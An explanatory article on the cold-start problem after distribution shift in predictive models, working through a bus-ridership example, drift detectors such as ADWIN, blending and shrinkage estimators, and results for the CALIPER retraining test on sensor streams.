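# The cold-start problem after distribution shift: reacting quickly to a change or waiting for enough data

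## What a change in the data does to a trained model

A predictive model learns a rule from past observations and applies it to new ones. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the process that generates the observations a distribution shift. After a shift, the model's rule describes the old process, and there are not yet enough observations of the new one to learn another rule. This is the cold-start problem after distribution shift. Economists call a shift a "break", and researchers who study data streams (observations that keep arriving one after another) call it "concept drift".

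Suppose a bus company accurately forecasts each day's passengers on one line from the weekday, the weather and the school calendar, using three years of ticket counts. Then a metro line opens under the same street. The next morning's forecast is far too high, and the forecaster has only one day of data on how people travel now. If she fits a new model after a week, it may treat the effects of a rainy Tuesday or a Saturday football match as regular patterns. If she waits three months for more data, the company runs half-empty buses in the meantime. *When to Retrain after Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) describes the same problem for streams of sensor readings, where updating early risks fitting temporary noise and updating late keeps an outdated model in use.

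Recommender systems also have a cold-start problem, but it arises because a new user or film has no history. After a shift there is plenty of history, but it comes from the old process.

### What fitting assumes

To fit a model is to choose, from a family of possible rules, the one that would have made the smallest errors on past observations. Each observation pairs some inputs x (weekday, temperature) with an outcome y, often called the label (passengers that day). For numerical forecasts the usual criterion is the average squared error over the N past observations:

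(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

The forecaster uses past errors to estimate the errors on future days. The estimate is good if N is large and the future days come from the same process as the past ones. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) states that machine-learning models typically rely on the assumption that the process stays the same. The fitting procedure does not check this assumption.

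After the metro opens, the sum above still measures error on the old process, and another three years of old ticket counts would only fit the model more tightly to habits that passengers have dropped. The model's excess error, meaning its expected squared error beyond the noise that no model could remove, now includes bias from learning a process that no longer holds, which more old data cannot reduce. A new model trained only on observations made after the shift avoids this bias but has estimation error, which comes from having too few observations and shrinks as their number n grows.

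### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs and p(y | x) describes how the outcome depends on the input. Either factor can change without the other.

A change in p(x) alone is called "virtual drift" or "covariate shift". *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a program that detects cars in images. The weather alters the images, but what counts as a car stays the same. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. Such a model can still predict poorly on freezing days because it has seen few of them. Its old observations are still valid, though, so the forecaster can keep using them.

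A change in p(y | x) is called "real drift", and it does more damage. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with a reader of property news who is looking for a flat and is interested in articles about dwelling houses but not holiday homes. If the news site hires a new editor, the style of the articles changes but the reader's interests don't. Once the reader has bought a house and begins to plan a holiday, the articles about holiday homes become interesting and those about dwelling houses don't, so every old observation about them is misleading. The metro line is also an example of real drift, because the same rainy Tuesday now brings fewer passengers. In practice the two kinds of change often occur together, as in card fraud, where customers' spending and fraudsters' methods change at the same time.

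The distinction also affects how soon a shift can be detected. Inputs are available at the moment of prediction, so a change in them can show up at once, while a change in the relation between inputs and outcome usually shows only in the outcomes. Cerqueira and colleagues tested this on seven real data streams. They shuffled each stream to remove any existing shifts, introduced a shift of known type at a random point, and ran fourteen detection methods on the result, with fifty trials for each combination of stream and shift. One method, ABCD(X), monitors only the inputs. Its recall (the share of shifts caught) was 0.96 when they suddenly scrambled the order of the input features, but zero when they relabelled one class as another and left the inputs alone. It also missed nearly all the shifts in which observations with high values of one feature stopped arriving, so even a change in the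 inputs can go undetected.

Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. Gama and colleagues distinguish sudden, incremental and gradual shifts. A shift is sudden when an engineer replaces a sensor with one of different calibration, and incremental when the sensor slowly wears out. In a gradual shift, the old and new patterns alternate for a while, as when a reader of property news keeps returning to stories about dwelling houses before losing interest in them. Some patterns recur, as fashions do, so a model from an earlier season may be worth keeping. A single outlier is not a shift and calls for no response, but when it first appears nobody can tell it from the start of a shift.

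The cold-start problem is clearest after a sudden shift, when the old model's error is already at its full size and there are no observations of the new process yet. During a gradual change, the old model is still right some of the time while those observations build up.

### The timeline after a sudden shift

Between the shift and the moment when a new model takes over, the forecaster passes through several stages, each with its own loss.

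| Stage | What happens | What the forecaster loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | The process changes and the old model stays in service | Every prediction now carries the old model's bias |
| Errors rise | Outcomes arrive and disagree with the predictions | The same bias, which at first looks like bad luck |
| Alarm | A person or a program concludes that something has changed | All the bias that built up before the alarm |
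| Collection | Labelled observations of the new process accumulate | More bias, for as long as the old model serves |
| Training | The forecaster fits a new model | Bias for the length of the training run, plus its computing cost |
| Takeover | The new model replaces the old | Bias ends and estimation error begins, large at first |

A later takeover increases the losses in the first five rows and reduces the loss in the last. *FARM* (2026), a system that sorts malicious software into families, adapts to a new family at once from a handful of samples and retrains in full only after it has gathered at least 100. Retraining raised the average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications and has a maximum of 1, from 0.85 to 0.94. The gain reflects the benefit of the extra samples but not the harm from less accurate classifications while the system was gathering them.

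The bus company learns its passenger numbers the same evening, but many forecasters wait far longer. The time between making a prediction and learning the true outcome is called label delay, and it pushes back every stage after the first. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that banks confirm fraud after a dispute, doctors confirm a diagnosis after laboratory results, and lenders learn of a default months after the loan. In credit scoring, the delay is typically fixed, for instance at a year, according to Gama and colleagues. With a one-year delay, a lender whose market changed in January would have its first complete post-shift label the following January.

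The harm from a label delay depends on how fast the process changes. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay by the number of observations over which the shift takes place. At a ratio of 0.25, the process that produced the label is still mostly in place when the label arrives, but at a ratio of 2 it is already gone. A sudden shift takes place over a single observation, so any delay longer than that puts the ratio above 1.

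Some labels never arrive. A bank does not find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, so after a shift it collects outcomes only for applicants its old model approved. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* rightly treats this as a separate problem from late labels, because waiting eventually produces a representative sample when labels are late but may never do so when the old model determines which labels are collected. One remedy is to obtain the true outcome for a random subset of cases.

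### Shift detectors

A shift detector is a test that monitors a stream of data or errors and raises an alarm when the stream seems to have changed. The best-known is ADWIN ("adaptive windowing"), which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. It keeps a window of a model's most recent errors, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. As new errors arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the two averages. If they differ by more than a threshold ε, it raises the alarm and drops the older part. The threshold is ε = √(ln(4L/δ) / 2m), where L is the length of the window, δ sets the tolerance for false alarms, and m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, which is small when either part is short. With 900 old errors, 100 new ones and δ at 0.05, the error rate has to rise by roughly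 20 percentage points before ADWIN reacts. Detecting a rise half as large takes about four times as many new errors. KSWIN, a later detector, uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the whole distribution of values in the two parts. The test measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions, so KSWIN can respond to a change in spread or shape even when the average stays the same.

Detectors thus have a small cold start too, because they need post-shift data before they can tell a change from noise. Cerqueira and colleagues gave each detector between 500 and 2,500 observations after the shift, depending on the stream, before counting a miss. ADWIN's recall across the four types of shift was still only 0.40 to 0.55 when the shifts were sudden and 0.10 to 0.34 when they were gradual. The experiment supplied every label immediately, so detectors that depend on labels would do no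 better where outcomes come late. More sensitive settings catch more shifts but also raise more false alarms.

An alarm also doesn't show how many observations a new model needs, which is the forecaster's main question. Fujiwara and colleagues point out that ADWIN and KSWIN indicate only whether and when a shift occurred.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) call shift detection ill-posed in *The Window Dilemma*. They argue that a detector compares two stretches of data, so what it finds depends on where the data is cut. If the average is climbing steadily, a cut near one end of the window describes that end well and the other badly, and a cut in the middle describes neither well. Outside simulations, there is also no list of true shifts to check the alarms against. The objection is strongest for slow change, because an abrupt shift has a right place to cut, and a detector that tries many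 cuts has a fair chance of landing near it.

### Retraining and incremental updating

The forecaster can use new observations in two ways. Retraining fits a new model to a chosen set of observations, usually a window. Incremental updating keeps adjusting the existing model as each observation arrives.

The result of retraining depends mostly on the length of the data window. According to Gama and colleagues, a short window reflects current conditions and lets the model adapt quickly, but the model performs worse than with a long window when conditions are stable. The window can have a fixed length, or it can shrink after an alarm and grow again in stable periods. Another option is to keep every observation and reduce its weight with age, for example as exp(−λj) for an observation j steps old. With λ = 0.01, an observation from 100 steps ago has about 37% of the weight of a new one.

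Incremental updating needs no stored data and no decision about when to start over. But it adapts slowly after a sudden shift, because an algorithm with no explicit way to forget old data reduces their influence only as new observations accumulate. A model that gives equal weight to a thousand old observations and ten new ones has hardly changed. Larger updates speed up adaptation but also make the model follow noise.

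Researchers disagree about whether an alarm should govern any of this. Gower-Winter and colleagues compared several learners on eleven data streams. Two were plain random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. One was refitted at regular intervals to all past data, the other only to the latest batch. Two other forests learned incrementally, and one of these replaced a tree when a built-in detector flagged it as stale. When all four learned on the same schedule, a plain forest had the highest accuracy on every stream. The one with all past data was best on eight streams. The one with the latest batch was best on a stream of electricity prices and two insect streams, one with abrupt and one with incremental change. Old data therefore helped more often than they hurt, though not where the researchers knew the process had changed. The shared schedule handicapped the incremental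 learners, and when they could update after every observation, the forest with the detector was the most consistent of all. These accuracies are averages over whole streams, so the first days after a shift have little effect on them.

A forecaster has several options besides trusting seven days of data or running the old model for three months. She can wait only until the new observations pass a test of whether there are enough of them, as Fujiwara and colleagues propose. She can fit a new model early and test it alongside the old one. Bach and Maloof did a version of this in 2008. They paired a stable model trained on a long history with a reactive one trained on a short recent window, and replaced the stable model when the reactive one began to outperform it. She can keep some old data in the training window, which adds a little bias but makes the estimates steadier. She can keep the old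 model and learn only a correction to it, which takes fewer observations than learning a whole model. Or she can keep several models of different ages and weight each by its errors on the latest data.

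## The simplest case: an average that jumps to a new level

Suppose the bus company has to forecast only one number a day, the passengers on a late-evening bus. For years the bus carried 60 passengers on average. Weather, events and chance made the daily count vary around that average with a standard deviation s of 10, and no forecast could remove this variation. Then the metro opens and the average drops to 55, a jump of D = 5. The forecaster doesn't know the new average, but she has n daily counts from after the opening and must forecast the next one.

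A model in this case is a number c. If the true average is μ, the expected squared error of forecasting c is s² + (μ − c)². The s² term comes from noise, so the excess error is (μ − c)², averaged over the samples from which the forecaster might have computed c. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that she knows the old average exactly from its long history and knows when the jump happened. We also assume that the noise has the same variance before and after the jump and is independent from day to day.

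### Old average or new average

The old average always differs from the true average by D, so its excess error is D², or 25, however many days pass. All of this error is bias. The average of the n new counts is unbiased but noisy. The sum of n independent counts has variance ns², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the new average has variance s²/n. This variance is its excess error, and all of it is estimation error. It is 100 after one day, 25 after four days and 6.25 after sixteen.

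The two excess errors are equal when D² = s²/n, so the crossing point is

n = s²/D²

or four days for this bus. The crossing point depends on the size of the jump relative to the noise. A jump half as large takes four times as long to reach it. If the average had dropped by one passenger, the new average would need 100 days to catch up with the old one, and if it had dropped by 20, a single count would be enough. The jumps that take longest to learn are also the cheapest to ignore. A jump of one passenger adds only 1 to an expected squared error that is already 100.

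Switching too early and switching too late both increase the forecaster's errors. Over the first sixteen forecasts after the opening, starting with the one she makes before she has any new count, her excess errors total 400 if she keeps the old average throughout. They total 357 if she switches to the new average after one count, 248 if she switches after four, and 273 if she switches after eight. Compared with switching after four counts, waiting four more days adds 25 to the total, while switching three days earlier adds 109.

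### The best blend

She doesn't have to choose. She can put a weight w on the new average and 1 − w on the old one. Write v for s²/n. The old average contributes an error of (1 − w)D and the new one contributes w times its noise. The noise is zero on average, so the two contributions don't interact, and the excess error of the blend is

(1 − w)²D² + w²v

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives (1 − w)D² = wv, and therefore

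w = D²/(D² + v) = nD²/(nD² + s²)

Putting this weight back into the excess error gives D²v/(D² + v), which is smaller than both D² and v.

| New counts n | Old average | New average | Best weight on new | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 16 | 25 | 6.25 | 0.8 | 5 |

The blend's excess error can also be written as s²/(n + s²/D²). This is the error of a plain average of n + s²/D² counts, so including the old average helps as much as s²/D² extra observations (four in this example). Over the first sixteen forecasts, the blend's excess errors total 171, compared with 248 for the best single switch. Blending helps most at the crossing point, where it halves the error, and helps less as one of the two averages becomes much better than the other.

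The same calculation works if the old average is an estimate. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) studies firms that want to use earlier experiments on their websites to sharpen the result of a new one. The earlier experiments tested related but different changes, so their results are biased. If the old average has variance V, the best weight on it is v/(D² + v + V), and blending lowers the excess error by v²/(D² + v + V). This reduction is positive for any finite bias, but it can be tiny. If the bus had lost 50 passengers, the best blend after four days would have lowered the excess error from 25 to 24.75.

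### Estimating the jump from the same few counts

The formula for w contains D, which the forecaster doesn't know. The obvious estimate is the difference between the new and old averages, which equals D plus the noise in the new average. Squaring this difference makes noise of either sign positive, so the expected square is D² + v. After one day, her estimate of D² would average 125 instead of 25, and the formula would then give the new count a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.2. The weight would be 0.67 instead of 0.5 after four days, and 0.83 instead of 0.8 after sixteen. She therefore moves to the new average too early, and the error is largest when she has the fewest counts.

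The noise that distorts the weight also distorts the new average, so the formula gives the new average the most weight when it happens to be furthest from the old one. Suppose the first count is 45. The estimated jump is 15, the weight on the new count is 0.69, and her forecast is 49.6, which is further from the true average of 55 than the old average of 60 was. With the correct weight of 0.2, she would have forecast 57.

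For normally distributed noise, the excess error of this estimated blend is about 56 after one day, more than twice the old average's 25. After four days it is about 19.6, which is lower than either average's, but the improvement is less than half of what the best blend would give. After sixteen days it is about 7.4, which is higher than the new average's.

No formula can remove this risk altogether. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, point out that the unknown bias, here the size of the jump, is at least as hard to estimate as the new average. When the old average is exact, the two are equally hard to estimate, because the estimated jump is the new average minus a constant. For a single average with normal noise, statisticians proved in the 1950s that any method that beats the plain new average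 for some sizes of jump must do worse for others.

Oberst and colleagues therefore ask how large the bias can be before blending does harm. In one simulation, with equally precise old and new averages, the estimated blend helped until the bias reached about two standard errors of the new average (a standard error is the typical size of its noise, √v). Four of the five methods they compared did worst at a bias of three to five standard errors, large enough to hurt but too small to show up clearly in the data. If the old average is known exactly, the limit drops to about one and a half standard errors. In the bus example, the jump reaches this limit after about nine days, because √v shrinks as counts accumulate while the jump stays the same. Even beyond it, if the forecaster knows the size of the noise, the estimated blend's excess error is at most 2.25 times that of the new average for any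 jump, and about 1.25 times at worst if the noise is normal.

To avoid the link between the weight and the average, Zhang and colleagues estimate the weight from one part of the sample and compute the averages from the other. This is practical with hundreds of observations, but with four counts it would leave two for the new average and double its estimation error.

Another approach is to blend old and new data only if a test allows it, but the outcome then depends on what the test has to establish. Oberst and colleagues examine a rule that pools the data unless the test detects a difference. Zhang and colleagues propose one that borrows from the old data only if the test gives convincing evidence that the bias is small. A handful of counts can seldom establish either, so just after a shift the pooling rule usually keeps the old data and the borrowing rule usually drops them.

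Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, also keep old data by default. They forecast how large a portfolio's losses could become. To choose each forecast's window, they first fit it to a long window and check how much worse it does on recent data than forecasts fitted to shorter windows. They estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce by repeatedly drawing random samples from the recent data and refitting the forecast to each one. They then keep the longest window whose gaps are no larger than chance would produce. For an average that jumps once, they prove that the method almost always rejects a window that is too long if the jump is large enough and the samples are long. In tests on market data, their forecasts responded to the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic sooner than forecasts from fixed-length windows.

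### Three or more averages at once

The forecaster can do better if the company runs several bus lines and cares about the total error over all of them. James and Stein's *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961) gave a formula that beats the plain new averages when there are three or more of them, whatever their true values. The formula pulls the averages towards zero, but *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) states that the total error stays below that of the plain averages whichever fixed point the statistician chooses. The natural choice after a shift is the set of old averages.

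Let there be k lines. Write aᵢ for the old average of line i, xᵢ for its new average, and T for the sum of the squared differences (xᵢ − aᵢ)² over all lines. The forecast for line i is

aᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)v/T) · (xᵢ − aᵢ)

The formula requires at least three lines, and the noise in the new averages must be independent and normal, with the same known variance v. James and Stein also give a version for unknown variance.

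The formula blends the old and new averages, with a weight set by the data. T estimates the sum of the squared jumps plus kv. If every line jumped by D, then (k − 2)v/T is close to v/(D² + v) for large k, which is the old average's weight in the best blend. The noise in a single squared difference can badly distort the estimated jump, but much of that noise averages out over many lines. At k = 2 the old average's weight is zero, so the formula returns the plain new averages. At k = 1 the weight is negative, which would push the forecast away from the old average.

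James and Stein also calculated the error. The total excess error is

v · [k − (k − 2)² · E(1/(k − 2 + 2K))]

where E stands for the expected value and K is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean ΣDᵢ²/2v. If no line has jumped, K is always zero and the total is 2v, however many lines there are. As the jumps grow, the total rises towards kv, the error of the plain new averages, but never reaches it. Take ten lines that all behave like the late-evening bus. The excess error per line is then 36.5 after one day, 15.5 after four and 5.4 after sixteen. The corresponding errors for the best blend, which requires knowing D, were 20, 12.5 and 5. After one day the formula is still worse than keeping the old averages, at 25 per line, because James and Stein's guarantee covers only the comparison with the new averages.

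The guarantee also covers only the total error. Suppose the metro affects one of the ten lines, which loses 16 passengers, and the other nine don't change. After four days the total excess error is 157, against 250 for the plain new averages. The nine unchanged lines have an excess error of about 9 each, but the affected line has about 72, against 25 for its own new average. Because the overall change is small, the formula pulls every line back towards its old average, including the affected line, where the old average is wrong. If the company mainly needs a good forecast for that line, it should use the line's own new average.

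The result doesn't depend closely on its assumptions. *Stein Estimation for Spherically Symmetric Distributions* (2012) reports that the formula still beats the plain averages if k − 2 is replaced by any constant between 0 and 2(k − 2), though k − 2 is the best choice. It also reports that some formulas of this type work for every noise distribution that is equally spread in all directions, not only the normal one. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tried such formulas on baseball batting averages, toxoplasmosis infection rates and a computer simulation. In each case the squared error was less than half that of the plain averages.

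### Models with more coefficients

Most forecasters need more than an average. Suppose the forecast is a weighted sum of p inputs, such as temperature and rainfall, and the forecaster estimates the p weights (the coefficients) by least squares, which picks the values with the smallest squared error on the data. If the inputs are normally distributed and the true relation is linear, the excess error of a model fitted to n new observations is

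s²p/(n − p − 1)

for n greater than p + 1. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a short proof. For a given set of inputs, the errors in the coefficients have a spread of s² times the inverse of a matrix that adds up the products of the inputs over all observations. Averaging this inverse over possible samples produces the factor 1/(n − p − 1), and adding up the p coefficients produces the p. The inverse is large when the observations hardly vary in some direction, for example when every hot day was also dry. Noise then decides almost entirely how the model divides the effect between heat and dryness. With n only just above p, there is nearly always such a direction.

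With p = 20 coefficients, the excess error is 20s² at n = 22 observations, 5s² at n = 25, s² at n = 41 and about 0.25s² at n = 100. At n = 25, the total expected squared error is therefore six times the noise variance, which is usually far more than the error of an outdated model.

The crossing point follows from the formula. If the old model has bias B, the new one catches up at

n = p + 1 + ps²/B

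For the late-evening bus, B was 25 and s² was 100, and the new average needed four counts. A regression with 20 coefficients and the same B and s² needs 101 observations, and each extra coefficient adds five.

A better fitting method cannot shorten the wait much unless it uses outside information. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) shows that least squares achieves the smallest possible worst-case error over all coefficients the true relation might have. It also shows that normally distributed inputs are almost the easiest case, so other inputs would help little. But the worst case includes coefficients unrelated to the old ones. After most shifts the old model still gives some idea of the new coefficients, and a forecaster who uses it can beat the formula, just as the blend beat the new average. Economists have worked out how this trade-off changes for regressions when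 the old data are limited too.

### Flexible models

For a linear model, the estimation error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. For models that can fit curves of unknown shape, it falls more slowly. Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, calculate how much more slowly for models fitted to weighted past data. They split the excess error into a learning error, which depends on the amount of data and the flexibility of the model, and a drift error, which depends only on how the process changed and where the weights lie. If the forecaster uses only the n observations since the last break, the drift error is zero and the learning error is at most a constant times c/nᵇ, where c reflects the complexity of the model and b determines how quickly the bound falls as n grows.

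For a linear model with p coefficients, b is 1 and c is proportional to p. For step functions, which divide the range of a single input into intervals and predict a constant in each, b is 2/3. For a neural network with p inputs, b is 2a/(2a + p), where a measures how smooth the true relation is. When a = 2, the slope of the relation changes only gradually. The table leaves out logarithmic factors, which grow very slowly.

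| Model | b | Data needed to halve the error | Extra wait if the jump is half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 times as much | 4 times as long |
| Step functions, one input | 2/3 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Neural network, 4 inputs, a = 2 | 1/2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| Neural network, 10 inputs, a = 2 | 2/7 | 11 times | 128 times |

The last column applies the crossing-point argument, in which the learning error c/nᵇ equals the squared size of the change when n is proportional to that size raised to the power −2/b. The rates are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they don't give the error of a particular network after a given number of days. Brock and Nagler also assume that the forecaster adjusts the size of the network to the amount of data. Still, the rates match the best achievable ones for unchanging data up to logarithmic factors, so they are slow because an unknown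 curve is hard to learn, not because the proof is weak.

The split also gives a reason to keep a little old data. If a window reaches back past the break, the drift error grows with the square of the share of old observations, so a small share adds very little error. The learning error starts to fall as soon as the window grows. According to Brock and Nagler's bound, the best share is about bc/(2Δ²nᵇ), where Δ is the size of the change, provided that the inputs are distributed as before. For the late-evening bus after sixteen days, the best share is 12.5%, or a window of about eighteen days. That window has an excess error of 5.9, compared with 6.25 for the sixteen new counts alone. The best blend reached 5 because it used the old average's entire history, not just two days of it. In Brock and Nagler's simulation, a series of 2,048 observations had a small jump 256 observations before its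 end, and the best window was close to 256 observations long.

### When n observations count for fewer

All these calculations treat the new observations as independent, but counts from consecutive days rarely are, since a cold spell or a school holiday affects several days at once. Brock and Nagler give an example in which every run of m observations shares the same noise, so M observations carry only as much information as M/m independent ones. If the noise changes only once a week, four weeks of daily counts carry as much information as four independent observations.

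Partial dependence has a milder effect. Suppose each day's noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halves with each further day. Four counts are then worth about two independent ones, and sixteen about six. For the late-evening bus, the new average takes eleven days instead of four to become as accurate as the old one.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of observations. Brock and Nagler measure this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights when the weights add up to 1. Exponential weights that shrink by 1% per day have an effective sample size of about 200. But sixteen days after the metro opens, counts from before the opening still have 85% of the weight, and the excess error is nearly 19.

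The first observations after a shift may also be unusual. If the metro is free in its first week, the late-evening bus might carry only 50 passengers a day that week before settling at 55. The average of those seven counts then has an excess error of 39, with 25 from bias and 14 from noise. This is worse than the old average's 25, although the earlier arithmetic put the crossing point at day four. After a second, ordinary week, the bias falls to 2.5 passengers and the excess error to about 13. Unusual inputs cause a similar problem in regression, because the formula s²p/(n − p − 1) relies on the days in the sample resembling the days to come.

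## Waiting for enough new data: the CALIPER test on sensor streams

For the late-evening bus, the number of days before the new average becomes more accurate than the old one depends on the size of the jump, which the forecaster doesn't know. Fujiwara and colleagues propose CALIPER, a method for judging from the new observations alone whether there are enough to train on. It applies to streams of sensor readings, where the task is to forecast the readings themselves. It runs from the moment a shift detector raises an alarm until the forecaster trains a new model.

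### The case for waiting

Fujiwara and colleagues limit their argument to sudden shifts. They note that most practical progress so far has been on gradual change, where adjusting the old model works well. For sudden shifts, they recommend training a new model only on post-shift data and using the old model until the new one is ready. A model trained too early would give erratic forecasts and soon need replacing.

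They define enough data as the smallest n for which

Pr(L(fₙ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here fₙ is the model retrained on the first n observations after the alarm, and L(fₙ) is its expected error on future observations of the new process. The forecaster chooses ε, the largest error she will accept, and δ, the largest probability of exceeding it that she will accept. She can't compute the n that meets these limits, because L depends on observations that haven't arrived yet. She could estimate L by training a model at every n and testing it on held-back observations. With a neural network, that would require a full training run at each step, and holding back observations would shrink an already small sample. Fujiwara and colleagues therefore look for a substitute that doesn't require training the model.

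The definition doesn't include the old model's error. If the bus forecaster accepts an average excess error of 6.25, she waits sixteen days whether the metro took 5 passengers or 20. But if it took 20, the new average is better than the old one after a single count.

### The test step by step

One dataset comes from a car with five sensors that record its speed and acceleration. After each new reading, CALIPER goes through four steps.

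1. It normalises all the readings since the alarm, so that distances between them are comparable. The newest reading is the outcome to predict, and the one before it is the query. Every earlier pair of successive readings is a reference case: the state of the car at one moment, and its state at the next.
2. It measures the distance rᵢ from the query to each reference state, divides it by the average distance, and gives the case the weight exp(−θrᵢ). The parameter θ controls how local the weighting is, and it takes the values 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. CALIPER computes the effective sample size of the weights at θ = 16 and goes on only if it is at least C(d + 1), where d is the number of sensors and C is 3.
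3. For each θ, it fits a linear regression to the weighted reference cases, predicts the newest reading from the query, and records the error.
4. It adds each error to a running total for that θ. If the totals never rise as θ goes from 0 to 16, it triggers retraining on all the readings since the alarm. Otherwise it waits for the next reading.

With d sensors and a constant, the regression has d + 1 coefficients for each predicted signal. The threshold in step 2 is three effective observations per coefficient, or 18 for the car. A larger θ puts more weight on fewer cases, so a sample that is large enough at θ = 16 is large enough at every other value.

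Reaching the threshold of 6 can take far more than six readings, because cases far from the query count for very little. At θ = 16, a case at the average distance from the query has a weight of about one ten-millionth. If a single sensor's readings were spread evenly over their range, only about one in sixteen would count, and reaching the threshold would take about 96 readings. If two sensors varied independently and their readings filled a disc evenly, a query at its centre would need about 650. Real sensors tend to move together, which lowers these numbers, but Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that distances become unreliable with very many signals. For streams of images, they expect that the forecaster would first have to compress the data.

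In another respect the threshold is too lenient, because the formula for the effective sample size treats the query's closest neighbours as independent. A car's state changes little from one moment to the next, so many of those neighbours may be readings taken just before the query that carry much the same information. Also, each running total contains only one error when the sample first reaches the threshold, and because forecasts for neighbouring values of θ are similar, these errors can fall in the required order by luck. A diagram in the paper shows a pattern that lasts over consecutive updates, but the published algorithm triggers retraining the first time the pattern appears.

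### Why falling errors indicate learnable data

The test relies on state dependence, which means that similar states have similar successors. A car that brakes in a bend at 50 km/h will behave much as it did the last time it braked under those conditions. Researchers who study nonlinear systems have long used this property in S-Map, a forecasting method that also fits regressions weighted by distance.

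A regression fitted only to close neighbours has less bias, because a curved relation is nearly straight over a short distance, but more estimation error, because it uses fewer data. If the forecasts keep improving up to θ = 16, the window must contain enough close neighbours for the reduction in bias to outweigh the added estimation error. With too few readings, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and concentrating on them adds estimation error without removing much bias. If the readings were pure noise, narrowing the neighbourhood would only make the forecasts worse.

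Linear processes are a problem for this test. If the next reading is a weighted sum of the current ones plus noise, the regression with θ = 0 already has the right form and uses all the data. Local regressions are then no better on average and usually a little worse, so the totals would fall in the required order only by chance. The forecaster might wait a long time without passing the test, although a linear model is the easiest kind to learn from a small sample.

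Fujiwara and colleagues prove that a window which passes the test by a clear margin is more state-dependent than one which fails by a clear margin. The proof assumes that the next state is a function of the current one plus noise, and that the function doesn't change too abruptly. They don't prove that state-dependent data lead to good retrained models, but argue informally that a known bound on the gap between a neural network's training and test errors is tighter when similar states are followed by similar states. Their guarantees also don't cover processes with strong hidden or outside influences, such as passenger counts, which depend more on the weekday and the weather than on the previous day's count. For the guarantees to apply, the forecaster would have to include those influences in the state.

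CALIPER needs no separate labels because each reading is the outcome for the one before it. This is of limited help to a lender, because the test could show that the stream of loan applications had become predictable again, but not which of the new applicants will repay.

### Results on four kinds of data

Fujiwara and colleagues tested CALIPER on recordings of human movement, a simulated chemical plant that develops faults, the car sensors, and simulated chaotic systems. They trained kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarity to past cases; a small neural network with 32 hidden units; and a Transformer, which relates all the observations in a sequence to one another. An appendix adds an ensemble of randomised decision trees. Each model forecast 1, 15 and 30 steps ahead from the latest 30 readings. ADWIN or KSWIN raised the alarms. The researchers compared CALIPER with retraining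 on a fixed 128, 512 or 2,048 readings after each alarm, and with incremental updating without retraining.

The table shows the small network's average squared errors when ADWIN raises the alarms. The scales differ between datasets, so the errors are comparable only within a row.

| Data | 128 readings | 512 readings | 2,048 readings | CALIPER | Incremental updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human movement | 9.9 | 23.9 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 412.6 |
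| Chemical plant | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 1.79 | 3.70 |
| Car | 2.17 | 2.20 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.41 |
| Chaotic systems | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 71.8 |

The best fixed size was 128 readings for human movement, 512 for the plant and the chaotic systems, and 2,048 for the car. It also depended on the model: on human movement, the Transformer did best with 2,048 readings, and its error was 42% higher with 128. A forecaster can't know the best size in advance, and a bad choice can greatly increase the error. With 512 readings, the small network's error on human movement was more than three times as high as with CALIPER.

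CALIPER's results are more mixed than the summary by Fujiwara and colleagues, which says that it matches or exceeds the best fixed size. In 32 comparisons of average squared error, covering four datasets, four kinds of model and two detectors, CALIPER had a lower error than all three fixed sizes in 14, tied with the best in two, and did worse than the best in 16. Its error was never more than 16% above that of the best fixed size, so it is a safe choice for someone who doesn't know which size to use. It takes little computing time compared with training. Changing C to 2 or 4, or the largest θ to anything between 12 and 20, barely changed the errors on three of the datasets. On human movement, setting the largest θ to 18 or more increased the error.

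On human movement, CALIPER's advantage comes from the longer forecasts. One step ahead, the small network's error was 2.2 when trained on 2,048 readings and 3.4 with CALIPER. Thirty steps ahead, it was 21.3 with 2,048 readings and 10.3 with CALIPER. On the car data with KSWIN alarms, the errors under the two rules differ by at most 0.001 for three of the four models, which suggests that both rules retrained at about the same times.

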